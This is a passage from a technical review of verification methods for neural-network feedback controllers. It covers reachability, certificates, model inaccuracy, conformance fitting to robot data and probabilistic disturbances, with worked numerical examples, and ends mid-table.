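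On MountainCar, a standard task in which a car has to climb a hill, the second penalty reduced the deviation between simulated and real runs from 3.05% of the state range to 0.07%. Across three such tasks and a braking car, the method's bounds on how well the system met its specification were 1.9 to 69 times tighter than with a GAN. This comparison favours the model without latent variables partly because that model has no variation to bound. If the same position can look different at noon and at dusk, the proof covers only one of the two pictures. The camera model is also partly fitted to one controller, so an engineer who retrains the controller may have to retrain the camera model too.

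*Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) keeps the variation but represents it with latent variables that are measurable conditions, such as lighting, each with a stated range. The state determines the geometry of the scene, and the latent variables change its appearance by rescaling and shifting values in the network's last layers. The network learns directly from simulated frames labelled with the state and conditions. For colour images of a car approaching an obstacle, it has 29,000 parameters, compared with 3.86 million for an earlier GAN, and reproduces unseen frames more accurately than the GAN.

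They verified the braking car on a grid of 10,000 cells and compared their results with those of Cai, Fan and Bak, who introduced the benchmark in 2025.

| Camera model | Verifier | Verified | Falsified | Unresolved | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAN, grey images | Cai and colleagues | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 | 374 |
| GAN, grey images | Akinwande and colleagues | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 |
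| Physical latent variables, colour images | Akinwande and colleagues | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 |

The program had not yet analysed most of the unresolved cells in the last row. Backward analysis from the unsafe set, combined with forward analysis as in FABRIC, proved 3,774 of the 6,536 verified cells in the grey version.

These results took hundreds of GPU-hours for a plant with only two state variables, distance and speed. The colour version also replaces the benchmark's original attention-based perception network with a simpler convolutional one. In about ten GPU-hours, the procedure verified 120 cells with the simpler network and only ten with an attention network of the original size. The images came from a driving simulator, and as Akinwande and colleagues acknowledge, no formal guarantee connects the camera model to the camera. The same is true of the other camera models described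 here. *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees* (2025) also uses a GAN as the camera model, but aims for a partly probabilistic guarantee.

### Treating the loop as a black box

The survey describes several alternatives to set propagation as more flexible or less dependent on a model. They require different amounts of information about f, and most provide a weaker guarantee in exchange.

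*Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Control Systems* (Zhang, Ruan and Xu, 2023) describes DeepNNC, a tool that uses the Lipschitz bound from the beginning of this section. DeepNNC treats the whole closed loop as a function from the starting state to the state at a chosen time. To find the lowest value of a state variable, it runs the loop from a few starting states and computes the lower bound for each interval between them. It keeps adding starting states in the interval with the lowest bound until that bound is close enough to the lowest value found so far. It finds the highest value the same way. DeepNNC doesn't need access to the plant's equations or the network's weights.

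On six small benchmarks, DeepNNC took between 0.4 and 3.7 seconds and was on average 56 times as fast as Verisig 2.0. Its errors do not build up from one control period to the next, because every run is an ordinary simulation. Its reachable sets had 1.8 to 26 times the area covered by 1,000 simulated runs, but were smaller than the sets the other tools in the comparison produced. When several starting values are uncertain, however, DeepNNC has to nest one search inside another, so the number of runs grows exponentially with the number of such values.

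The difficulty is the Lipschitz constant. DeepNNC estimates it by multiplying the steepest slope between neighbouring test points by a safety factor greater than 1. In the running example, runs from −1, 0 and 1 all give a slope of 0.2. With a safety factor of 2, DeepNNC would use L = 0.4, and a fault confined to a narrow interval around x = 0.37 would not change this estimate. Zhang and colleagues prove that the tool's bounds are sound whenever it stops, but one step of the proof requires a true Lipschitz constant. They show that the estimate exceeds the true constant only in the limit of ever finer intervals. Unless the user knows a valid constant, the bounds are therefore a well-informed guess rather than a proof.

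The method also assumes that a finite constant exists. For the bouncing ball, the speed at 0.45 seconds jumps by almost 8 metres per second as the starting height passes 0.992 metres, so no constant is large enough.

### Sensitivity analysis

Sensitivity analysis, which Manganaris and colleagues call a slightly more flexible alternative to set propagation, also begins with simulated runs. For each run, it estimates how much a small change in the starting state would change the later state, and uses this estimate to cover the neighbouring runs.

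The drag example from the discussion of plant equations, ẋ = −x², shows that one run and its sensitivity are not enough for a guarantee. The starting speed lies in [0.9, 1.1] and the exact solution is x₀/(1 + x₀t). A run from x₀ = 1 reaches 0.9091 after 0.1 seconds, and its sensitivity there is 1/(1.1)², or about 0.826. Multiplying this by the starting radius of 0.1 gives a radius of about 0.0826 around 0.9091, so the estimated reachable set is [0.8264, 0.9917]. The true set is [0.8257, 0.9910]. The estimate misses the slowest runs because sensitivity is higher for slower starts.

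The estimate becomes a proof if the program uses the largest sensitivity over the whole starting set, which is about 0.842. The resulting enclosure, [0.8249, 0.9933], contains every run. But finding that maximum again requires a formula for f or a known limit on how fast runs can drift apart. Without either, sensitivity analysis still works with any simulator and gives a good approximation, but it may leave out reachable states. Engineers can also use sensitivities from simulation to help refine the sets in set propagation.

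### Hamilton-Jacobi value functions

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability assigns a safety value V to every state. Let l(x) be the distance from x to the unsafe set, counted as negative inside it. The value V(x) is the smallest l along a run from x within the time horizon, under the worst possible disturbances. The state is safe if V(x) is positive. If states with |x| ≥ 1.5 are unsafe in the running example, a run from x = 1 starts at a distance of 0.5 from the unsafe set and then moves away from it, so V(1) = 0.5. With the badly trained controller −0.1x, a run from x = 1 reaches 1.61 after five steps, so V(1) = −0.11.

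In continuous time, V satisfies a partial differential equation that contains the product ∇V · f. Conventional solvers compute V on a grid, so they need f at each grid point under the worst disturbance. They can handle strongly nonlinear plants and sets of almost any shape, but at 100 points per variable, a plant with twelve variables needs 10²⁴ grid points. The solution is also approximate, both at and between the grid points, so a rigorous proof would have to bound its error.

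In *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025) apply such a solver to camera-based control without modelling images. They assume that the perception system reports the true state plus an error within stated limits, and the solver applies the worst such error at every moment. For a taxiing aircraft similar to the one above, they derived the limits from errors observed on simulated test images. If the limits cover 99.68% of these errors, an aircraft that starts on the centre line provably stays on the runway for 20 seconds. If they cover 99.7%, the same controller is unsafe, although controllers with other steering gains pass. The result is very sensitive to rare perception errors, and the maximum size of these errors is hard to estimate from a finite set of test images.

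Lin and colleagues also compared their Hamilton-Jacobi method with NNV on a simple rover with three state variables. The set of states that NNV could not rule out as dangerous was 1.9 times as large as theirs over a horizon of 0.5 seconds and 3.2 times as large over 2.5 seconds. They chose the test themselves, and NNV enclosed its sets in boxes after every step, which causes the wrapping effect. Both methods used the same formula for the rover's motion, so the advantage of the Hamilton-Jacobi method was greater precision, not a weaker requirement on the model.

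Training a neural network to approximate V avoids the grid. Manganaris and colleagues describe two ways to do this. One adapts reinforcement learning and needs only simulated experience, not an explicit model. The other trains the network to satisfy the partial differential equation at sampled states, which takes less data but requires known dynamics. Both methods check only sampled states or runs during training, so the network may output a positive value for an unsafe state outside those samples. Learning V without an explicit model therefore does not prove safety unless someone checks the learned function over the whole state space afterwards.

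### Certificate functions

A certificate is a function whose existence proves a property of the closed loop. A barrier function B proves safety if it meets three conditions:

1. B(x) ≤ 0 for every starting state.
2. B(x) > 0 for every unsafe state.
3. If B(x) ≤ 0, then B is also at most 0 at the next state.

No run can then pass from the starting set to the unsafe set. For the running example with starting states in [−1, 1], B(x) = x² − 1 is a valid barrier. It is at most 0 on the starting set and at least 1.25 on the unsafe states. At the next state, 0.2x, B equals 0.04x² − 1, which is negative whenever x² ≤ 1. This calculation proves safety for all time, while set propagation covers only a chosen horizon. A Lyapunov function similarly proves that the system settles near a target, because its value keeps decreasing along every run.

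The survey lists "not requiring an explicit system model" among the advantages of certificate methods, which is true of the search for a certificate. A program can represent B by a neural network, run the machine or a simulator, and adjust B whenever a recorded step violates a condition. But the third condition applies to the next state from *every* state with B(x) ≤ 0. In continuous time, it constrains ∇B · f along the boundary where B = 0. If a hidden fault sends the state from 0.37 to 5, then x² − 1 is not a valid barrier, and recorded steps from other states will not reveal this.

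Manganaris and colleagues explain that learned certificates may not satisfy their conditions, because training checks only a finite set of runs. They describe newer methods that verify the conditions with automated solvers for logical and arithmetic formulas. Like set propagation, these solvers need a formula for the next state or for f. The survey's claim that certificates need no explicit model therefore applies only to unproven certificates. Its criticism of set propagation also applies to certificates proven with these solvers.

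Certificates avoid accumulating errors because the third condition involves only one step. But they require finding a suitable function, and Lin and colleagues note that for some barrier methods designed to tolerate perception errors, a valid barrier may not exist if the errors are too large.

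## What the proof says when the model is inaccurate

A proof by set propagation shows that if the real plant obeys the model and starts in a permitted state, it stays inside the computed sets up to the horizon. The proof assumes that the plant obeys the model, and this assumption needs evidence about the physical plant from outside the calculation.

Researchers usually state this condition as an assumption. In *Verification of Autonomous Systems with Optimal Controllers*, for example, Le, McCandless and colleagues (2026) assume that the plant has a "known state evolution function". Their controllers plan ahead with a rough model of the plant and adjust the plan to reduce a predicted cost. For a pole balanced on a cart, the controller predicts the motion in steps of 0.2 seconds, twice the control period. Errors in this rough model do not make the proof unsound, because the verifier analyses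 the commands the controller actually computes. However, the proof can be unsound if the verifier's own plant model is wrong, because the analysis never checks that model against a real machine.

In the running example, if the real plant multiplies the state by 1.3 instead of the model's 1.2, a state that starts in [−1, 1] can reach ±0.3 after one step, which is outside the proven set [−0.2, 0.2].

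An engineer can restore the guarantee by adding a bounded disturbance w to the model:

x⁺ = 1.2x + u + w, with −0.1 ≤ w ≤ 0.1.

For states in [−1, 1], the real plant differs from the old model by 0.1x, which is at most 0.1 in size, so every real step is also possible in the new model. The new model's exact set is [−0.3, 0.3] after one step. Its radius then falls to 0.16 and 0.132 and approaches 0.125. The real plant's set has radius 0.09 after two steps and 0.027 after three, so the plant stays inside the computed sets.

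If the engineer knows that the error is in the gain (the factor 1.2), the model can instead allow any gain between 1.1 and 1.3. The loop then multiplies the state by a number between 0.1 and 0.3, and the radius shrinks to 0.3, 0.09 and 0.027, exactly as in the real plant. The disturbance gives a looser result because it allows an error of 0.1 even at x = 0, where the real plant has none. But it covers errors of any form, such as friction the engineer forgot, as long as they never exceed 0.1.

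If the true gain is 2.1, the real loop is x⁺ = 1.1x, and a run from x = 1 passes 1.5 at the fifth step and keeps growing. The proof is still correct for the original model, but no disturbance of fixed size can extend it to the real plant. The plant differs from the model by 0.9x, so the engineer would first try a disturbance of ±0.9, which covers the difference for x in [−1, 1]. With this disturbance, the set after one step is [−1.1, 1.1], where the difference can reach 0.99. Raising the disturbance to ±0.99 produces a still larger set, and so on.

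The same check succeeds for any gain error up to 0.8, which is two-thirds of the modelled gain. A crude model is therefore good enough to prove that this loop stays within [−1, 1]. If the state must settle within ±0.1, a disturbance of fixed size has to stay below 0.08. How accurate the model must be depends on how tight the specification is and how strongly the loop damps errors. Manganaris and colleagues write that set propagation needs "highly accurate" models, but they do not relate the required accuracy to either factor.

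### How a small model error grows

For a plant that moves continuously, a standard bound gives the worst-case distance d between the real machine and the model at time t, when both start in the same state. The bound holds if the real rate of change never differs by more than ε from F(x), the rate of change of the modelled closed loop, and if F has a Lipschitz constant L.

Two effects can increase d. The model error adds at most ε to its rate of change, and the gap that has already opened adds at most Ld. The gap therefore grows at a rate of at most Ld + ε. Solving this equation from d = 0 gives

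d(t) ≤ (ε/L)(e^(Lt) − 1).

The bound also holds for a controller that samples and holds its commands, if L is the plant's sensitivity to its state plus the product of the plant's sensitivity to the command and the controller's Lipschitz constant.

With L = 2 and ε = 0.01, the bound is 0.03 after one second and 110 after five. If the state is a position in metres, a model that is wrong by a centimetre per second could place the machine 110 metres from its true position after five seconds. Improving the model helps little, because at late times a model ten times as accurate reaches the same error bound only ln(10)/2 ≈ 1.15 seconds later.

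Some loops reach this bound. If the model is ẋ = 2x and the real rate is always 0.01 higher, the gap equals the bound at every moment. But the loop ẋ = −2x also has a Lipschitz constant of 2, because the constant is the same whether runs separate or approach each other. In this loop, feedback shrinks a gap of d at a rate of 2d while the model error widens it at a rate of at most 0.01, so the gap never exceeds 0.005.

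More generally, any number μ that limits how fast neighbouring runs separate can replace L in the formula. If μ is negative, the gap always stays below ε/|μ|. Stabilising controllers tend to draw neighbouring runs together, so the gap for a well-controlled machine is usually far smaller than the worst case. With several state variables, runs may drift apart before they converge, and a negative μ may exist only if distance is measured with more weight on some variables than others.

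A verification tool benefits from this convergence only if its enclosures preserve it. Suppose a tool analyses the running example with the disturbance of ±0.1 but passes only the range of the command to the plant calculation. Each step of the analysis then multiplies the effect of earlier disturbances by 2.2, although the real loop multiplies it by 0.2. After five steps, the disturbances alone add 4.2 to the radius of the enclosure, compared with 0.125 in an exact analysis. A loose analysis can therefore make the model seem to need much more accuracy than the machine requires.

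### A verified racing car that hit the wall

In *Case Study*, Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2019) verified neural controllers for a small racing car and then drove the car. It ran at constant throttle through hallways with right-angle turns, reaching about 2.4 metres per second. The controller set the steering ten times per second using readings from a LiDAR, which sends out laser rays and measures the distance to the first obstacle each one hits.

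The analysis modeled the car and its LiDAR sensor separately. The car model was a standard one for front-steered vehicles, with two state variables for position, one for speed and one for heading. The researchers estimated its constants from the real car. They left out sideways slip because most verification tools did not support the arctangent in its formula, and reported that the omission made no significant difference to the predictions. The LiDAR model calculated the length of each ray from the car's position and heading and the positions of the walls, on the assumption that every ray returns from the first wall in its path.

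The researchers trained 12 controllers, each using 21 of the 1,081 rays in a full scan. They trained six with the reinforcement-learning algorithm DDPG and six with a newer one, TD3. They then used Verisig to try to prove that a car starting anywhere in a 20-centimetre range would stay at least 0.3 metres from the walls for seven seconds. To keep its enclosures small, Verisig split this range into pieces at most half a centimetre wide. It proved the property for seven controllers. It ran out of time or crashed on the other five, so it remained unknown whether they were safe.

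The test hallway had the same dimensions as the modelled one. The researchers drove each controller ten times with most of the reflective surfaces covered and ten times with them uncovered. They counted a run as safe if the car did not hit a wall, a less demanding property than the one Verisig had proved. Adding up their results by group gives the following numbers of safe runs.

| Controllers | Surfaces covered | Surfaces uncovered |
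|---|---|---|
| DDPG, verified (2) | 18 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| DDPG, not verified (4) | 36 of 40 | 20 of 40 |
| TD3, verified (5) | 46 of 50 | 45 of 50 |
| TD3, not verified (1) | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| All (12) | 109 of 120 | 76 of 120 |

If the models had been accurate, the seven verified controllers would never have crashed. One of them hit a wall in all ten runs with the shiny surfaces uncovered. Ivanov and colleagues trace the crashes to LiDAR faults. A shiny surface can deflect a ray, which makes the sensor report open space in that direction. A few such faults occurred even with the surfaces covered.

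With the surfaces covered, the verified controllers were safe in 91% of runs and the unverified ones in 90%. This difference is too small to support the researchers' conclusion from these runs that verification correlates strongly with safe behaviour. With the surfaces uncovered, the figures were 67% and 58%, but the training algorithm explains this difference better than verification does. TD3 controllers did well whether or not Verisig had verified them, and among the DDPG controllers the verified ones did worse.

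The difficulty of the proof was a slightly better guide. Verisig could verify the five TD3 controllers with 0.5-centimetre pieces, and each was safe in nine of ten runs with uncovered surfaces. The two verified DDPG controllers needed 0.2-centimetre pieces. One was safe in none of its ten runs and the other in two. Ivanov and colleagues suggest that a controller that needs smaller pieces may be more sensitive to changes in its input. However, some controllers that Verisig could not verify at all were safe in eight or nine runs.

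The researchers reproduced the faults in simulation by removing five rays near the turn. Four controllers tested this way were safe in 24%, 51%, 75% and 83% of simulated runs. In the real hallway with uncovered surfaces, the same four had been safe in zero, four, nine and nine of ten runs. The researchers could therefore have included the fault in the model, but a sound tool could not then have verified these controllers, because they can crash when rays are missing. They tried to train a controller that tolerates the fault but failed.

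Adding the fault would also make the analysis much harder. A lost ray can cause a large error, changing a measured distance from one metre to the sensor's five-metre maximum. If any five of the 21 rays may fail, there are 20,349 combinations for each scan, and the car takes 70 scans in seven seconds. Verisig already had difficulty with the fault-free model, where some rays could hit more than one wall and it had to follow each case separately.

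### Timing and arithmetic

The model can also be wrong about how the controller runs. The 2026 competition happened to test this in its single-pendulum benchmark, where the pendulum starts between 1.0 and 1.175 radians from upright. The controller must bring the angle to between 0 and 1 radian within half a second and keep it there for another half-second. CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach verified this for a controller that updates its command every 0.05 seconds. immrax falsified the same specification when the feedback was continuous. Sasaki and colleagues report that a simulated run from the largest starting angle and speed does not reach the permitted range in time.

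Both verdicts can be correct, because they concern different closed loops. The pendulum's equation, the network and the starting set are the same in both, so changing the feedback timing by at most 0.05 seconds is enough to reverse the verdict. The delayed loop does better, which is unexpected because delays usually make control worse. This is possibly because the pendulum is moving towards upright, so a held command is based on a slightly larger angle and pushes slightly harder.

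The sample-and-hold result is more relevant to a digital controller. In the standard loop, the network computes its command instantly, but a real computer needs time and may occasionally be late. A specification with so little margin may also be sensitive to these delays. Sasaki and colleagues mention attitude control as another benchmark on which the two kinds of feedback can lead to different outcomes, but their report is inconsistent. The results table lists immrax's verdict as falsified, while the text describes the benchmark as verified.

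A deployed network can also compute a different function from the one the verifier analysed, even with the same weights. Computers round the result of each operation, so the order of operations can affect the answer. In double-precision (64-bit) arithmetic, evaluating 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ from left to right gives 0, because 2⁵³ + 1 rounds to 2⁵³, while 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives 1. The order in which a network adds its terms can depend on the processor, the software library and the number of inputs it handles at once.

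Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, used this effect to build networks that behave differently on different computers. They started with a network that recognises handwritten digits and added neurons that detect the precision of the arithmetic or the order of a sum. When such a neuron is triggered, it changes the network's answers, and accuracy falls from 98.11% to 0.11%. One of these networks, run in PyTorch on a graphics processor, worked normally on batches of ten images but failed on single images.

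Szász and colleagues tested eight verification tools in ten configurations, including three versions of β-CROWN, a method that α,β-CROWN also uses. Every configuration missed the hidden behaviour in the network that detects precision and in the hardest of the networks that detect order, but all of them found it in the easiest order-detecting network. A tool can correctly bound the network's exact mathematical output and still miss the behaviour, because the deployed network may compute a different output. The researchers also prove that interval arithmetic covers the deployed result if it uses the same precision, rounding and order of operations as the deployed network. This guarantee no longer holds if the order is unknown or varies from run to run.

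The attack works only if someone has tampered with the weights. The detecting neuron in the hardest network adds 512 ones, then 2⁵³, then −2⁵³. The exact answer is 512, but the computer gets 0 if it adds 2⁵³ first. None of the eight computing environments in the experiment triggered this network's hidden behaviour.

For an ordinary controller, rounding acts as a small disturbance. A classical result limits the rounding error in a sum of n terms, added in any order, to about (n − 1)uS, where S is the sum of the terms' absolute values and u is 2⁻⁵³ in double precision and 2⁻²⁴ in single precision. For 64 terms of size 1 in single precision, the limit is about 0.00024. For the neuron with 2⁵³ in its weights, it is about 1,000, so a verifier that allowed for this error would have found that the output could be 0. The verifier has to include this allowance at every layer, which widens the enclosures,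 and it requires knowing the lowest precision that the deployed computer will use. Szász and colleagues expect that verifiers for deployed networks will need strong assumptions about the computing environment.

### Fitting the model to measurements

A formal model can at least make such mismatches easier to find, because its assumptions are explicit. In *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025) studied a car with a neural controller on a highway. Using a theorem prover instead of set propagation, they proved that the car never collides with cars ahead or behind in its lane, even if its reaction time and braking force vary. In the process, they found that the written specification was inconsistent with the simulator supplied with the task. They tried to fix the inconsistencies and found numerous counterexamples that pointed to problems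 in the training environment.

Matthias Althoff's group at the Technical University of Munich has developed a more systematic approach for real machines. It starts from a simple model and enlarges the model's uncertainty until its reachable sets cover what the machine does. The aim is reachset conformance. *Reachset-Conformant System Identification* (Lützow and Althoff, 2024) defines a model as conformant if, in every possible test case (a planned starting state and a planned sequence of inputs) and at every time step, its reachable set contains every output the real system can produce. Safety properties carry over from the model to the machine exactly when this condition holds.

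Reachset conformance applies only to measured outputs, so a simple model can represent a machine with many hidden variables. It also applies to each time step separately, while the stricter trace conformance requires the model to reproduce every measured run as a whole. Reachset conformance therefore permits simpler models with smaller uncertainties.

The identification procedure works as follows.

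1. The engineer chooses a form for the model and includes uncertainty sets for the starting state and the disturbances, with adjustable sizes.
2. The machine runs through a series of test cases while sensors record its outputs.
3. A program chooses the sizes that make the reachable sets as small as possible while still containing every measurement.

If the plant's equations are known, the last step is a linear program, which a computer can solve quickly. The method can also estimate unknown constants or learn the equations from the data, but this is a harder optimisation problem, and it may not find the best solution. Any solution it accepts still covers the measurements, but its uncertainty may be larger than necessary.

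In the running example, suppose the real gain is 1.3 and the engineer records three steps of the closed loop. The state goes from 1 to 0.3, from 0.5 to 0.15, and from −0.8 to −0.24. The model with gain 1.2 predicts 0.2, 0.1 and −0.16, so the errors are 0.1, 0.05 and −0.08. The smallest symmetric disturbance that covers them is ±0.1, the same disturbance that repaired the proof earlier. If the program may also adjust the gain, it finds 1.3 and needs no disturbance.

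The choice of verification tool can affect whether the guarantee carries over to the real system. Programs often cannot compute exact reachable sets and use enclosures instead, so a measurement may lie inside the enclosure but outside the model's exact set. Lützow and Althoff explain that in that case safety properties carry over only if the later verification uses the same algorithm or a looser one. Switching to a tighter tool would mean repeating the conformance check.

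### Results on real robots

*Reachability-based Identification, Analysis, and Control Synthesis of Robot Systems* (Liu, Schürmann and Althoff, 2021) applies the procedure to a six-joint robot arm. The control software cancels the known forces on the arm, so each joint should behave like a point mass whose acceleration the controller sets. The cancellation is imperfect, so the model includes bounded disturbances and a bounded measurement error to cover the remaining error.

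The researchers recorded 33 minutes of movements to random targets. They took a reading every four milliseconds and treated each one as the start of a new test case, which gave 497,880 per joint. They then fitted six models, each in only seconds. The simplest contained only the motion of the joint, while the most detailed added both the software that estimates the joint's speed and the communication delay between the arm and the controller.

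All six models covered the recorded data, but the detailed ones did so with much smaller reachable sets. For the first joint, the most detailed model reduced the total size of the sets by a factor of about 15. The unexplained acceleration fell from 2.2 to 0.76 radians per second squared.

The differences mattered more when Liu and colleagues used the models to design new controllers. A program chose the controller's settings and the size of the disturbances together to make the reachable set of the tracking error as small as possible. The researchers then ran the arm with the new settings and checked whether the measurements still lay inside the model's reachable sets. If not, they added them to the data and repeated the procedure.

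For the first joint, the simplest model led to a position gain of 10,000, while the most detailed one led to about 370. The models without the delay produced high gains that made the real arm unstable. The disturbances needed to cover the new measurements were then so large that no acceptable controller remained. Only the two models that included the delay led to a stable design. With the most detailed model, the new measurements were inside the predicted sets on the first attempt.

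This result counts against the survey's claim that set propagation needs highly accurate models. The successful model was a linear approximation that treated each joint separately and left a substantial part of the acceleration unexplained. It did have to include the delay, however, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that it takes experience to know which effects matter. Their controllers were linear, so the study does not show that the approach works with a neural network controller. In principle it can, because a conformant model is a plant model with bounded disturbances, which set-propagation tools can accept.

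Contact with objects requires a further extension, because the moment of contact is uncertain too. In *Efficiently Obtaining Reachset Conformance for the Formal Analysis of Robotic Contact Tasks*, Tang and Althoff (2024) use a model that switches between modes, each described by a linear equation. They add uncertainty to the motion within each mode and to the switches between modes, and fit the size of that uncertainty to recorded data. They tested the method on two robots with three degrees of freedom each and report that it can substantially reduce testing in industrial applications.

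### What measurements cannot establish

The definition of reachset conformance covers all possible test cases, but an engineer can record only some of them. Lützow and Althoff state that conformance "can only be checked for the given samples but not be proven in general". Even if the proof about the model is rigorous, the claim that the model covers the machine's behavior is therefore an inference from the recorded tests.

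Suppose the recordings in the running example include only states between −0.5 and 0.5. The largest error is then 0.05, and the program sets the disturbance to ±0.05. From x = 1, the fitted model predicts a next state of at most 0.25, but the real machine reaches 0.3. The engineer could notice that no recording started near 1, but would find it much harder to notice that all recordings come from one floor surface, one temperature or one set of tyres if nobody had thought of these as variables.

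The robot arm shows that a large dataset does not solve this problem. The simplest model had covered almost half a million test cases per joint before it led to an unstable controller. Many of these cases overlapped, since each began four milliseconds after the one before, and all came from an arm running with moderate gains, at which the delay caused little trouble. Liu and colleagues partly attribute the failure to this lack of variety. They add that reachset conformance does not transfer stability from a model to a machine in any case, and that deliberately testing unstable behaviour could endanger the robot and its operator.

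Retraining a neural controller may produce states and commands that the old recordings of the plant do not contain, so the engineer has to check the plant model again even though the plant has not changed. Statistical methods can estimate how often new runs will leave the predicted sets. For example, if 1,000 independent runs all stay inside, the engineer can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.3% of future runs will leave them, as long as those runs take place under the same conditions.

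An engineer can also check the model while the machine operates. After each step, a monitor compares the measured state with the set the model predicted from the previous state. In the running example with a disturbance of ±0.1, the model predicts that a machine at x = 1 will next be between 0.1 and 0.3. If the real gain is 2.1, the machine moves to 1.1, and the monitor detects the error after one step. Prebet and colleagues describe their formal model as a foundation for such monitors and for shields, which replace a controller's unsafe commands.

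Detecting the error is useful only if the machine can still do something safe. A car can brake, and a proof that braking prevents a collision may need little more than the distances, the speeds, and limits on reaction time and braking force. Those limits are easier to establish than a full model of the car. A drone may have no comparably simple manoeuvre if its model is found to be wrong in mid-air.

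## What a deterministic model leaves out

The disturbance of ±0.1 that repaired the proof for an inaccurate gain also changed the kind of model. Without it, each state of the running example had exactly one possible next state, and with it each state had a whole interval of them. For the closed loop in this example, the three kinds of model introduced earlier take these forms:

- In the deterministic model, x⁺ = 0.2x.
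- In the set-valued model, x⁺ = 0.2x + w, where w can take any value between −0.1 and 0.1 and can change at every step.
- In the stochastic model, x⁺ = 0.2x + w, where w is a fresh random draw at every step from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1.

Set propagation handles set-valued models directly, so the survey's claim is wrong if "deterministic" means that the model cannot contain any uncertainty. If the word means only that the model cannot contain probabilities, the claim is right about the basic method, although several extensions now add them.

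### Bounded disturbances

The soundness argument for enclosures still holds when a state has several possible successors. Let Φ(E) be the set of all states that can follow some state in E under some permitted disturbance. A larger E still has a larger image, so the guarantee carries over from each step to the next as before. The calculation hardly changes either, since a zonotope tool just adds a term 0.1ε with a new variable ε at every step, as it does for an undecided neuron.

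A proof for the set-valued model holds for any probability distribution of the disturbances, even if the disturbances depend on one another or an adversary chooses them. But the analysis must let the disturbance change from step to step. Consider the loop x⁺ = −0.9x + w, with w again between −0.1 and 0.1, starting from 0. A constant disturbance never takes the state beyond 0.1 in magnitude, but one that alternates between −0.1 and 0.1 pushes the state further from 0 at every step, with its magnitude approaching 1. A tool that treats w as an unknown constant would miss this growth.

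### Uncertainty in published benchmarks

Published studies often include less uncertainty than the method allows. In *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, Clavière, Asselin and colleagues (2020) analyse the ACAS Xu networks together with the flight equations. They state that their closed loop is deterministic and call this assumption important for their soundness proof. The intruder may first appear anywhere on a circle of radius 8,000 feet around the drone, with any heading that takes it into the circle. It then flies straight at 600 feet per second. If it turned at 1.5 degrees per second for ten seconds, it would end up about 780 feet from its predicted position, which is more than the 500-foot separation that defines a collision in this model. An analyst could include such turns as a bounded disturbance, but the enclosures would be wider.

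The cruise-control benchmark in the 2026 competition has the same limitation. The cars' starting positions and speeds lie in intervals, but the lead car brakes with a constant command of −2 for all five seconds. With a command of −3, the lead car would be about 10 metres further back at the end. The proof does not cover this case, although a tool could replace the −2 with an interval.

The unicycle benchmark includes a disturbance to the acceleration, but it is bounded by ±0.0001. If the controller does not react, the disturbance can change the speed by at most 0.001 and the distance travelled by about 0.005 over the benchmark's ten seconds. The goal region, by comparison, measures 1.2 by 0.4. Sasaki and colleagues report that JuliaReach models this disturbance as a constant with an uncertain value, so its proof covers only part of the specified behaviour. Success on this benchmark is therefore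 weak evidence that the tools cope well with disturbances.

VerticalCAS is a more serious test. In this benchmark, nine networks help a pilot avoid an aircraft ahead by advising once per second whether to climb, descend or do neither. For most advisories the pilot may choose among three accelerations. Over ten steps this allows up to 59,049 sequences of choices, and the specification requires all of them to be safe. The choices matter because ten seconds at an eighth of gravity, the mildest nonzero option, changes the altitude by about 200 feet, while the danger zone extends 100 feet above and below the other aircraft.

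The organisers allowed tools to fix one choice in advance if they could not handle all the choices efficiently. CORA and CROWN-Reach analysed two versions. In the first, the pilot always picks the middle acceleration, and in the second, the one that brings the aircraft closer together. JuliaReach analysed only the first version. Wherever two tools analysed the same case, their verdicts agreed.

| Initial climb rate (ft/s) | Middle acceleration | Worst acceleration |
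|---|---|---|
| −19.5 | Verified | Verified |
| −22.5 | Verified | Falsified |
| −25.5 | Falsified | Falsified |
| −28.5 | Falsified | Falsified |

At −22.5, three tools verified the middle version, which removes the uncertainty from the model. The original specification is false there, because it allows a pilot who makes the worst choices, and that pilot enters the danger zone.

Even the row for −19.5 does not prove the original specification, because the "worst" choice is the worst only for the current step. A milder choice gives a different climb rate, so the networks may issue different advice a second later and make the encounter more dangerous. A full proof would have to follow every choice, or enclose the accelerations in an interval and split the set whenever it leads to more than one advisory. Set propagation can do both in principle, but doing so efficiently was difficult enough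 here that the tools analysed a simpler problem.

### What a set cannot express

A reachable set does not show how likely each state is. In the set-valued model, the radius of the set approaches 0.125, which a run can approach only if the disturbances keep pushing in the same direction. If each disturbance were drawn independently and uniformly from [−0.1, 0.1], fewer than one run in 2,000 would be beyond 0.12 at any given late step. The set still includes these states, so a specification that excludes them cannot be verified.

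Safety requirements can be probabilistic. Clavière and colleagues quote a typical aeronautics requirement that a catastrophic failure must have a probability below 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. A proof that failure is impossible would meet this requirement, but many machines have no such proof.

The stochastic version of the running example uses a normal distribution, which gives some probability to every interval, however far out. The strict reachable set after a single step is therefore the whole line, and the system counts as unsafe for any bounded safe set. To prove anything useful, an engineer must accept a small probability of failure, such as 0.001 over 50 steps.

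One way to do this is to truncate the noise. A normal variable is more than 4.27 standard deviations from its mean with a probability of about 0.00002, so the probability that this happens at least once in 50 steps is at most 50 × 0.00002 = 0.001. In all other runs, w stays within ±0.427, and the engineer can treat it as a bounded disturbance. The noisy run then stays within 0.427/(1 − 0.2), or about 0.53, of the noise-free run with the same starting state.

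This bound allows for 50 large disturbances in the same direction, which is far less likely than a single one. A tighter bound uses the spread of the accumulated noise. The loop shrinks each disturbance to a fifth of its size at every later step, so the variance of the distance approaches

0.01 × (1 + 0.04 + 0.0016 + …) ≈ 0.0104.

The standard deviation is about 0.102, and 4.27 times this is about 0.44. The failure probabilities over 50 steps again sum to at most 0.001. If the specification requires the state to stay within ±0.5 at late steps, when the noise-free run has almost reached 0, this bound proves it but the first one does not.

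The difference is much larger in a loop that damps disturbances slowly.

| Loop | Distance bound from cutting the noise | Distance bound from the spread |
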